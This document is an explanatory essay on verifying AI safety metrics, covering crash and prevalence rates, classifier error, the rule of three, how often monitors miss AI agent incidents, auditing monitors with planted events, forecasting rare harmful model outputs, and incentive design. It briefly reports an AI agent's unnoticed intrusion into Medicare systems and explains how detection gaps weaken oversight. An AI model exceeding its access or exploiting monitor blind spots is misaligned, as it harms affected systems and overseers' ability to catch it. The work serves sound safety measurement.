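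Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%, though the two studies cover different periods and define these crashes differently. Waymo did slightly worse than humans in Austin, where the sample was small.

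Waymo's crash rate is probably the best-verified safety rate for any AI system. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, the regulator can investigate gaps, and Waymo publishes the report numbers so that anyone can repeat its calculation. But the rules don't require companies to report mileage. Waymo is the only one of its competitors to volunteer it, so IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for any other company, and its rate for Waymo relies on mileage that Waymo supplied. Santoro is therefore too optimistic when he writes that regulators can compare these rates across companies.

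A rate per mile also depends on which miles are counted. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) finds from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. A rate per passenger mile would therefore be almost double the rate per mile. Empty cars also have no occupants to injure, which slightly lowers the injury rate. Waymo points out that its rate of airbag deployments, which doesn't depend on passengers, shows a similar improvement.

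California's "disengagement" reports show how a rate can fail even with a good denominator. The state began collecting them in the 2010s from companies testing self-driving cars with a person at the wheel. A disengagement happens when the technology fails or the test driver has to take over for safety. People then divided each company's miles by its disengagements and ranked the companies by the result.

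A company that tests self-driving cars influences its own count of disengagements. It trains the test drivers, tells them when to take over, and decides afterwards whether each takeover was necessary for safety. Suppose its drivers take over 100 times in 100,000 miles. If the company classes 80 of those takeovers as cautious rather than necessary, it reports 20 disengagements, and its cars appear five times as reliable. It can also lower the rate by testing on easier roads. Ranking companies by this rate rewards them when their drivers wait longer to take over, which is unsafe. Counting how often staff had to stop an AI agent would create the same incentive to wait.

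A crash with an injury is much harder to reclassify, because there is usually another person involved and often a police report.

### Sampling instead of waiting for complaints

Many harms go largely unreported. Few people file a complaint about every hateful post they see, and a user in a mental-health crisis may not know that a chatbot made things worse. Companies can instead estimate prevalence, the share of interactions or users that show a given harm or warning sign. They draw a random sample of all activity, whether or not anyone complained about it, label each item, and calculate the share that is harmful.

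Facebook (2019) compared measuring the prevalence of harmful content to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The company samples views rather than posts, so a violent video that a million people watch counts far more than one nobody opens.

Measuring rare harms precisely takes large samples. If 0.1% of views are harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 10 of them, and chance could easily make it 5 or 15. A sample of a million would give a precise estimate but take a huge amount of labelling. A company can reduce that work by sampling suspicious items more often. If it samples them at ten times the normal rate and gives each a tenth of the normal weight, the estimate remains unbiased.

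Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes the results twice a year. These are the notable changes in the latest edition of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*.

| Share of views | Last quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

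Meta attributes the rise in violent content to events in the world, which is plausible. If so, the prevalence of such content on a platform can rise even when the platform's moderation hasn't gotten worse.

A rate can also change because the company measures it differently. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of nudity on Instagram "appeared to increase" from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% after Meta changed how it trained reviewers, which affected how they labelled the samples. In the same update, Meta said it would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, beginning with its next reports. Facebook's figure for nudity then fell by almost a third. Meta attributes the fall to better enforcement using large language models, and it may be right, but an outsider can't tell how much of the fall came from the new way of measuring.

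The rate of wrongful removals also depends on whether the denominator is all content or only removed content. In its March update, Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced. It later reported that its "enforcement precision", the share of removed content that really broke the rules, was about 91% on Facebook, so about 9% of removals were mistakes.

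Comparing platforms is harder still. YouTube publishes a similar figure, the violative view rate, but each company measures content against its own rules, so a platform could lower its prevalence by loosening them. Coverage also differs. According to *Prevalence metric*, Meta's measurement covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views and excludes private messages.

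Outsiders can get around this by doing their own sampling. *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (Vincent and Crisan, 2026) describes a project that measured misinformation on six large platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia in October 2025. The results resembled those of its first round. *SIMODS Report 2* (Science Feedback, 2026) treats this as confirmation that the method is sound. That goes a bit too far, because similar results show that a measurement is stable, but a biased method can give the same wrong answer twice. The project's main advantage is that no platform controls the figures.

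### Auditing a prevalence figure

Meta has had its figures audited once, by the accounting firm EY. An earlier group of outside academics reviewed Meta's methods but could not confirm any of the figures because, as Facebook's *Exploring Feedback from Data and Governance Experts* (2019) acknowledges, the group had no access to user data.

EY got much further. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, EY had full access to the necessary data and to dozens of employees, and followed the professional standards that American accountants use for such examinations. It concluded that Meta had stated the metrics fairly. But the process was slow. Sarang (2020) announced the plan in August 2020, in *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*, and Meta published the result for the last quarter of 2021 in May 2022.

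The audit could show that Meta followed its own definitions, but not that those definitions capture what hurts people. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) also says that the company sometimes changes its policies and methods, including how it defines and measures enforcement. An audit of one quarter in 2021 therefore offers little reassurance about figures that Meta now produces partly with AI.

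### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The best-known prevalence figures for a chatbot come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates how many users show three kinds of warning sign.

| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
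| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These small percentages still represent many people, since 0.15% of every 100 million weekly users is 150,000. The per-user figures are three to seven times the per-message figures, so the choice between them affects how common the problem looks. The two suicide figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the per-message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The rows can't be added together, because one person may show several signs.

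OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of conversation and checked its definitions with mental health experts. It then used a system to flag matching conversations in real traffic. The company called the numbers initial estimates that might change materially, and warned that any system sensitive enough to be useful would also flag some harmless conversations.

But it didn't publish how many conversations it had sampled, how often the system was wrong, or a margin of error. Researchers can work out such figures themselves for public posts, but these conversations are private, so outsiders couldn't, though an auditor with access to the logs could.

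The estimates also don't measure harm. Some people are in crisis before they open ChatGPT, and the figures don't show whether the chatbot helped or harmed them. A better accountability metric would be the share of these conversations in which the chatbot responds badly. OpenAI estimated that an update cut such responses by 65% for both mental-health emergencies and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance, but it gave no starting level for real traffic. A 65% cut could be a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

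OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a second round of estimates. Its *Update on mental health related work* describes new tests that simulate long conversations, and reports that a California court has combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding. Its *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes a feature that helps ChatGPT detect risks that build up over time. Without repeated estimates made with the same method, nobody outside the company can tell whether the share of users in distress is rising or falling.

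### When most of the flags are false

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so companies use classifiers, which are programs that sort conversations into categories. Two numbers describe how well a classifier works. Sensitivity is the share of concerning conversations that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it does not flag.

Suppose that 0.1% of conversations are truly concerning, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. Out of a million conversations:

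| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly concerning | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,799 | 998,201 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 0.18% of conversations, nearly twice the true share of concerning ones, and more than half of the flags are false. It wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand, but there are 999 harmless conversations for every concerning one.

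If the company knows both error rates, it can work backwards to the true prevalence. The flagged share is made up of true and false flags:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives the correction:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.001799 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.000799 / 0.799, which is 0.1%.

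The correction only works if the assumed specificity is almost exactly right, because small changes in it give very different rates even when the flagged share and sensitivity stay the same.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.22% |
| 99.95% | 0.16% |
| 99.9% | 0.10% |
| 99.85% | 0.04% |

Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of labelling. If staff check 10,000 harmless conversations and find 10 false flags, the best estimate of specificity is 99.9%, but the data are consistent with anything from about 99.82% to 99.95%. At the bottom of that range, false flags alone would explain every flag, and the true prevalence could be zero.

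It is usually easier to have people review a random sample of the flagged conversations. In the example, they would find that about 44% of the flags are correct. Multiplying the flagged share by 44% and dividing by the sensitivity gives 0.1% again. The company still needs to know the sensitivity, which means looking for cases the classifier missed. Meta's *Precision metric* uses this kind of review to estimate how much of the content Meta removes broke its rules.

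False flags distort per-user figures even more, because the classifier could wrongly flag any of a user's conversations. At a specificity of 99.9%, someone who has 50 harmless conversations in a week would have about a 5% chance of at least one false flag. That is about 70 times the 0.07% of users who OpenAI estimated show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI must therefore have used a much stricter test, had people review the flags, or corrected the total afterwards. It hasn't said which, and knowing would help outsiders decide how far to trust the estimate.

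## What can be inferred about rare and unseen harms

Some of the harms that worry regulators most, such as a cyberattack by an AI agent that kills dozens of people, have no recorded cases, so their observed rate is zero regardless of the number of runs. Few people would accept zero as the true rate. But a record with no cases still gives some information about the true rate, and a short calculation shows how much.

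### The rule of three

Suppose each run of an AI agent has the same small probability p of causing a disaster, and the runs are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. Each run goes well with probability 1 − p. The probability that n runs in a row all go well is:

(1 − p)^n

If p were large, a long clean record would take remarkable luck. The usual convention is to rule out every value of p that would give the record less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

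upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the disaster rate after 1,000 clean runs is about 3 in 1,000. The true rate could be far lower, but the runs aren't enough to tell. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, one disaster during the test raises the 3 to about 4.7, and a second raises it to 6.3.

Drug companies use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance prefers this rule, even though it can make a side effect look more common than it is, and rejects dividing the number of reports from doctors and patients by the number of people taking the drug.

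The best-known use of the calculation in AI is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which estimated how far driverless cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. One death on the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

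Measuring the death rate takes much longer than setting an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to set an upper limit on the injury rate.

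Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, nearly the first of these distances. Those miles would support the claim only if nobody had died in a crash with one of the cars and the early miles, driven with older software, still count.

### When some incidents go unnoticed

The rule of three assumes that someone would have noticed a disaster. With a car crash that is reasonable. With AI agents, a clean record only means that nobody noticed an incident. If the detection rate is 25%, noticed incidents happen at a quarter of the true rate, and the rule limits only the noticed ones. To get a bound on the true rate, divide by the detection rate:

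upper bound on p ≈ 3 / (n × detection rate)

| Detection rate | Upper bound after a million clean runs | Clean runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 per million | 300 million |
| 25% | 12 per million | 1.2 billion |
| 5% | 60 per million | 6 billion |
| 1% | 300 per million | 30 billion |

A regulator who sees only the developer's reports also has to divide the upper bound by the reporting rate. If the developer detects 25% of incidents and reports 80% of those, a million runs without a report give an upper bound of 15 incidents per million runs.

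*Missing data as data* uses burglary to illustrate the problem. If 99% of a city's residents say they haven't been burgled, burglary there must be rare, but if only 10% say so and the rest don't answer, it might be common. Medical reviewers face the same problem when a trial reports no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells them to ask how many patients the trial followed, for how long, and how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects.

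The number of runs seldom limits what a large AI developer can infer about rare harms. OpenAI's review of its training and evaluation covered billions of runs. But OpenAI's monitoring had missed the Medicare intrusion, and if it would have missed every intrusion of that kind, the billions of runs in which it flagged nothing put no upper limit on how often such intrusions happened.

The detection rate can also fall while the system is in use. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many AI failures look plausible enough to pass as ordinary work and weaken the habits and institutions that would have caught them. For example, a reviewer who has approved hundreds of good answers may stop checking. If that cut detection from 25% to 10%, the bound would rise from 12 to 30 per million with no change in the record. The paper offers this as a perspective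 and doesn't estimate how common such failures are, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### What breaks the calculation

Aircraft engineers ran into the limits of this method decades ago. Civil aviation has long required catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this rate still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

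A test without failures is weak evidence that a program will run without failing for much longer than the test lasted. If an observer knows only that a program has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only 50:50. An observer who wanted even odds of a billion failure-free hours would first have to watch a billion failure-free hours. Someone who claims a million failure-free hours after testing for 1,000 must already have believed the claim before the test, and that belief needs its own scientific basis.

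Even when many copies of a system are tested at once, a rare failure can take impractically long to appear. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission. The first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear with 10 copies on test, and about 114 years with 10,000.

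AI developers could cut this wait to about 14 months by running a million copies of an agent in parallel. But Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that when testing becomes fast and cheap, the doubt shifts to the test equipment and the method of judging whether each result was correct. For AI agents, that again means doubt about the detection rate. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, although other engineers often credit them with one; the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

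**Runs of one model are not independent.** Software fails because of flaws in its design, and every copy has the same flaws. Suppose a million runs consist of 1,000 tasks repeated 1,000 times each, and whether the agent misbehaves depends entirely on the task. The runs then count as only 1,000 trials, and the bound is 3 per thousand. The tasks also have to resemble the ones customers will bring. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a program's reliability varies between environments, and that nobody knew how to calculate its reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

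The same problem affects safeguards. A developer might have one filter that checks requests, another that checks answers, and a monitor that watches what the agent does. Multiplying their failure rates gives the rate at which all three fail together only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli examined a similar assumption in aviation, where several teams write the same program separately and the system chooses its output by vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure is once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failures, and engineers who assumed independence would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of about a thousand.

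Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. A cleverly disguised request is probably hard for all of an AI developer's filters.

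**Developers replace their models within months.** The calculation assumes that the system and its use stay the same. Strigini pointed this out in a comment on the RAND mileage figure, quoted in Derek Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). To collect 1.2 billion clean runs in six months, a developer would need about 6.6 million a day, and it would have to start again with the next model.

A new model usually resembles the last one, so it would be too strict to ignore evidence from the earlier model. But Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and they warn that a repair can add a new fault worse than the old one. They also give a formula for judging a developer by its track record. If n products in a row have met a safety requirement, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten models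 that met the requirement, the eleventh would have a 1-in-12 chance of failing it.

**One event may outweigh all the others.** The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often something happens, but it doesn't measure how bad it is. Suppose a developer's agents cause 10,000 small incidents a year that cost $1,000 each, and have a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. The small incidents cost $10 million a year. The disaster costs $100 million a year on average, but in 99 years out of 100 it doesn't appear in the records. If the developer halves the small incidents and doubles the chance of the disaster, its recorded losses will almost certainly fall, while its expected losses rise from $110 million to $205 million a year.

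In a 2024 law review article, the legal scholar Noam Kolt calls such events "algorithmic black swans", after Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that few people see coming. Kolt argues that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. Ranking developers by recorded losses would also encourage policymakers to dismiss these risks.

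### Estimating how much goes undetected

The bound depends heavily on the detection rate, so a regulator would want to measure that rate, most directly by planting test events. An auditor stages 200 unauthorized actions in a developer's systems without telling the monitoring staff, and counts how many they catch. If they catch 50, the detection rate is about 25%. Allowing for chance, it lies between roughly 19% and 31%, so a million clean runs would give a bound between about 10 and 16 per million.

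The result can also correct a count of real incidents. If monitors that caught a quarter of the planted events noticed 5 real incidents, the best estimate is that about 20 happened. The rule of three applies to the test too, so a team that catches all 200 planted events could still be missing up to 1.5% of similar events.

The planted events have to be as hard to spot as the real ones, and no one can be sure that they are. An auditor can only stage kinds of misbehaviour that someone has thought of, and the developer built its monitors to catch those same kinds. If the monitors catch 25% of the planted events but only 5% of real ones, the bound should be 60 per million instead of 12. A developer that learns what the tests look like can also tune its monitors to them. Still, planting events is one of the few ways an outsider can measure detection without relying on the developer's own count,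 as long as the outsider chooses the events and keeps them secret.

Another method uses real incidents and needs two detectors that work separately. Suppose a developer's automated monitor finds 40 incidents in a set of logs, and a team of human reviewers, working without the monitor's results, finds 15. Six incidents appear on both lists. The monitor therefore caught 6 of the 15 that the reviewers found, or 40%. If it caught 40% of all incidents, the total must be 40 / 0.4, or 100. In general:

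estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

The two lists contain 49 different incidents, so about 51 are on neither. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked ones in the next.

The estimate assumes that the reviewers are no more likely to catch an incident the monitor caught than any other incident. That is often false, for the reason Littlewood and Strigini gave about hard inputs. There might really be 200 incidents, of which 100 were conspicuous and 100 left almost no trace. If the monitor finds 40 of the conspicuous ones, the reviewers find 15, and neither finds any of the others, the lists will look the same as before and the estimate will still be 100, which leaves out the incidents that left almost no trace.

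Detectors that search in different places cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If the monitor reads network traffic and the other list comes from customer complaints, the overlap may be small because few incidents are visible to both. A small overlap also makes the estimate unreliable. With 3 incidents in common instead of 6, the estimate doubles to 200, and with 10 it falls to 60.

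A regulator could itself supply the second detector, for example by collecting reports from organizations whose servers an agent has entered. But both detectors could miss the same intrusion. In the Medicare case, neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the government's detected the intrusion at the time, so it would have been on neither list.

### Extrapolating from the worst test outputs

The methods so far treat every run as either a failure or a success. Because a language model's output is partly random, a tester can learn more by sending the same prompt thousands of times and measuring how often the answer is harmful. This can reveal the risk from a prompt that fails once in 10,000 attempts, which would look safe in an ordinary test.

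Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, turned this into a forecasting method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add more prompts, and extend the trend to the much larger number of prompts that users will send.

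Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. These probabilities are 10^−4 and 10^−3, so the size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer from the worst prompt |
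|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.25 | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.69 | about 1 in 50 |

A prompt with probability p gets a score of −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as that score increases. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test.

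One test of the method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is imprecise by most standards, but useful when the alternative is a test that finds no failures. The errors were also more often overestimates, which are safer than underestimates. Across the main tests, the method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

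Tiny risks can add up across many prompts. If users send 100,000 prompts and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, starting from 1,000 test prompts. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

These forecasts should be treated with caution. To save computing time, most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, or of a key word in it, although a model could word the same instructions in many ways. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as were tested, while a popular model receives billions. The test prompts also came from the same source as the prompts whose results were being forecast. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to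 a model and that users find new uses for it, which their study didn't cover.

Butler and Finelli's warning about software models also applies here. Although experiments at moderate failure rates can prove that a forecasting method is wrong, they can't prove that it stays accurate at rates too low to observe.

Later work tries to measure these tiny probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling, which is like checking suspicious posts more often and giving each one less weight. The researchers sample answers from an unsafe version of the model and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the real model is to give it. If the unsafe version gives an answer 20% of the time and the real model gives it 0.002% of the time, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful answer.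 With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 for a single prompt. Ordinary sampling would probably need tens of thousands of samples to find a few failures.

Making an unsafe version generally requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders rarely have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses the harder case of models that a tester can only query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model so that forecasts of its worst behaviour become more accurate. That could help regulators, but a model whose failures are easy to forecast may still fail often, so forecast accuracy alone would be a poor safety metric.

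### Near misses

Near misses are an attractive metric because they are more common than serious events. Suppose that 1 in 500 unauthorized entries by an AI agent leads to serious damage. A developer with 100 entries a year should expect 0.2 serious events a year. If entries rise to 150, that is almost certainly a real change, but the expected number of serious events rises only to 0.3, and it would take decades to detect that difference by counting serious events alone.

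The calculation depends on the 1 in 500 figure, which nobody knows for a harm that has never happened. It also assumes that minor and serious events have the same causes. Two accidents in the oil industry show that this assumption can be wrong.

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. Workers had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent and caught fire. BP had been tracking its worker injury rate, which had been improving. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that the company had mistaken this for evidence that it had its major hazards under control. Most workplace injuries come from things like falls and strained backs, which a refinery can prevent with handrails and training even while its vents and alarms fall into disrepair.

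Better indicators were available. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same vent system had already released flammable vapour at least eight times between 1994 and 2004. These were near misses in the strict sense, because each needed only a spark to cause the kind of accident that eventually happened.

Five years later, on 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. Managers from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, had come aboard that day partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. The following year, Transocean told its shareholders that it had an exemplary statistical safety record in 2010. It used those statistics to help set its executives' bonuses.

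The Deepwater Horizon disaster also followed a near miss. In December 2009, the crew of another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, trusted a pressure test that seemed to show their well was sealed, and oil and gas then surged into it. The Deepwater Horizon's crew made a similar mistake four months later. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that they had never received the lesson from the North Sea incident.

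Injury rates were easy to verify, but they measured a real hazard that was the wrong one to track. An AI developer could repeat the error by reporting how often its chatbot gives rude or inaccurate answers and treating a drop in that rate as evidence that its agents won't break into servers. Near misses are more useful when they could have led to the harm in question. For intrusions, that could be an agent trying a password it found by accident, or getting past one barrier before another stopped it. A count of near misses still depends on detection and reporting as much as any other count.

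### Expert estimates for harms without precedent

When a harm has no cases and no obvious near misses, the remaining option is to ask experts to estimate its probability. They can draw on evidence that a count leaves out, such as how a model works, what attackers want, and how similar technologies have failed. Their estimates also give a regulator something to act on before the first disaster, when the rule of three gives only an upper bound on the probability.

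An estimate is more useful when experts break it into steps. For an AI-assisted attack, they might estimate the chances that a model can provide the crucial help, that someone will try to use it, that the safeguards will fail, and that the attack will then succeed. Testers can measure some of these, such as how often the safeguards fail. Experts have to estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Three unrelated steps at 10% each give a combined chance of 0.1%, but if a single cause produces all three, the combined chance could be as high as 10%.

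Experts should also allow for the possibility that their reasoning is wrong. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that they would emphasize this doubt more if they rewrote their original paper. It can easily account for most of the overall risk. Suppose an analysis puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is mistaken and the real risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the original estimate.

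An estimate of the probability of a rare disaster is almost impossible to verify. If one expert puts the chance of a certain disaster at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%, ten years without one had a 90% chance of happening under the first estimate and a 99% chance under the second, so the record hardly favours either. It would take about 330 years without a disaster for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1, and no AI model will be in service for that long.

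Outsiders can find out who chose the experts who estimated the risk, whether the developer pays them, and whether it published all their estimates or only the reassuring ones. They can also ask the same experts to predict events that will be settled within a year, such as whether a new model will get past a particular safeguard in testing, and score the answers. A good score shows that an expert is well calibrated on short-term questions, but it is weaker evidence that the expert is well calibrated about a disaster nobody has seen.

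## Weighing a verifiable proxy against an accurate measure

The metrics closest to the harm are usually the hardest to verify. A regulator who wants to tie a penalty to a metric may therefore have to choose between a test score that anyone can check but covers only part of safety, and a more accurate figure that is noisy or that outsiders can't confirm. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly in the case of employees. The underlying problem, which they call moral hazard, is that one party wants another to do something that takes effort or money but can't see whether they do it.

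*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), restates a principle that he and Steven Shavell each published in 1979: an extra signal is worth including in a contract if and only if it adds information about what the other party did. A noisy signal can still be worth including, because the contract can give it a small weight.

Holmström's example is burglary insurance. Suppose a customer's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much damage follows. The customer should then pay a fixed sum after any break-in and the insurer should cover the rest, because the size of the loss provides no further evidence about the precautions. Similarly, if a developer's precautions affect whether its agent enters a server but not what the server holds, a penalty meant to encourage precautions should depend only on whether the agent enters, not on the damage.

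That result assumes a single kind of effort, but safety work involves many kinds, some much easier to measure than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduced the standard model of this situation and illustrated it with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills on the test.

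### How much a metric is worth

Two papers by George Baker deal with metrics that differ from the real goal. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that rewarding such a metric generally fails to produce the best effort, even from someone who doesn't mind risk. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described every metric by the two properties in the title. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a simple version with two tasks and no risk. Adding Holmstrom and Milgrom's treatment of risk produces a short formula for the value of a metric. It needs five quantities:

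- **a** is the developer's effort on each task, a = (a₁, a₂). It costs the developer ½|a|², which means ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each extra unit of effort on a task costs more than the last.
- **f** is the effect of each kind of effort on true safety. The total gain in safety is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂.
- **g** is the effect of each kind of effort on the metric. The score is g·a plus random noise with variance σ².
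- **b** is the strength of the incentive, or how much the developer gains for each extra point of score. The gain could be a smaller fine or a cheaper insurance policy.
- **r** is the developer's risk aversion, or how much it dislikes a reward that depends partly on luck.

The developer's expected benefit, after subtracting the costs of effort and risk, is:

b(g·a) − ½|a|² − ½rb²σ²

The last term appears because noise gives the reward a variance of b²σ². The developer adds effort to each task until another unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens at a = bg. Its effort therefore depends on the metric and the reward, but not on true safety, f.

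With that effort, the public gains b(f·g) in safety. The reward itself only moves money between the two sides, so it cancels out. What remains is the surplus, meaning the value of the added safety minus the developer's costs:

surplus = b(f·g) − ½b²(|g|² + rσ²)

A stronger incentive raises the first term steadily and the second term faster and faster. The surplus is highest where its slope, f·g − b(|g|² + rσ²), is zero. This gives the best incentive strength and the surplus it produces:

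b* = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

best surplus = (f·g)² / (2(|g|² + rσ²))

The quantity f·g is large when the work that raises the score also raises safety. If it is zero, the metric is useless, no matter how precise it is. Noise and risk aversion appear only in the denominator, so they weaken the best incentive but never reduce it to zero. The scale of the score doesn't matter. If a regulator multiplies every score and its noise by 100, the best reward per point falls to a hundredth of what it was, and nothing else changes.

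### Fixing known failures and searching for unknown ones

Suppose a developer can do two kinds of safety work: fixing failures that existing tests reveal, and searching for failures nobody has thought to test for. A unit of fixing adds 1 to safety and a unit of searching adds 3, so f = (1, 3). The units are arbitrary. The best plan is 1 unit of fixing and 3 of searching, which adds 10 to safety and costs 5, leaving a surplus of 5.

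The regulator's first option is a test score that has no noise and that anyone can verify. It responds only to fixing, so g = (1, 0). The formula gives b* = 1, and the developer does 1 unit of fixing and no searching. Safety rises by 1 at a cost of 0.5, for a surplus of 0.5. This is only a tenth of the possible surplus, because searching earns the developer nothing. A larger reward lowers the surplus. At b = 2, the developer does 2 units of fixing, which add 2 to safety and cost 2, so the surplus is zero.

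The second metric gives both kinds of work their true weight, so g = (1, 3), but it is noisy. An expert team that spends weeks attacking the system might produce a metric like this.

| Cost of noise, rσ² | Best incentive strength | Safety added | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 190 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

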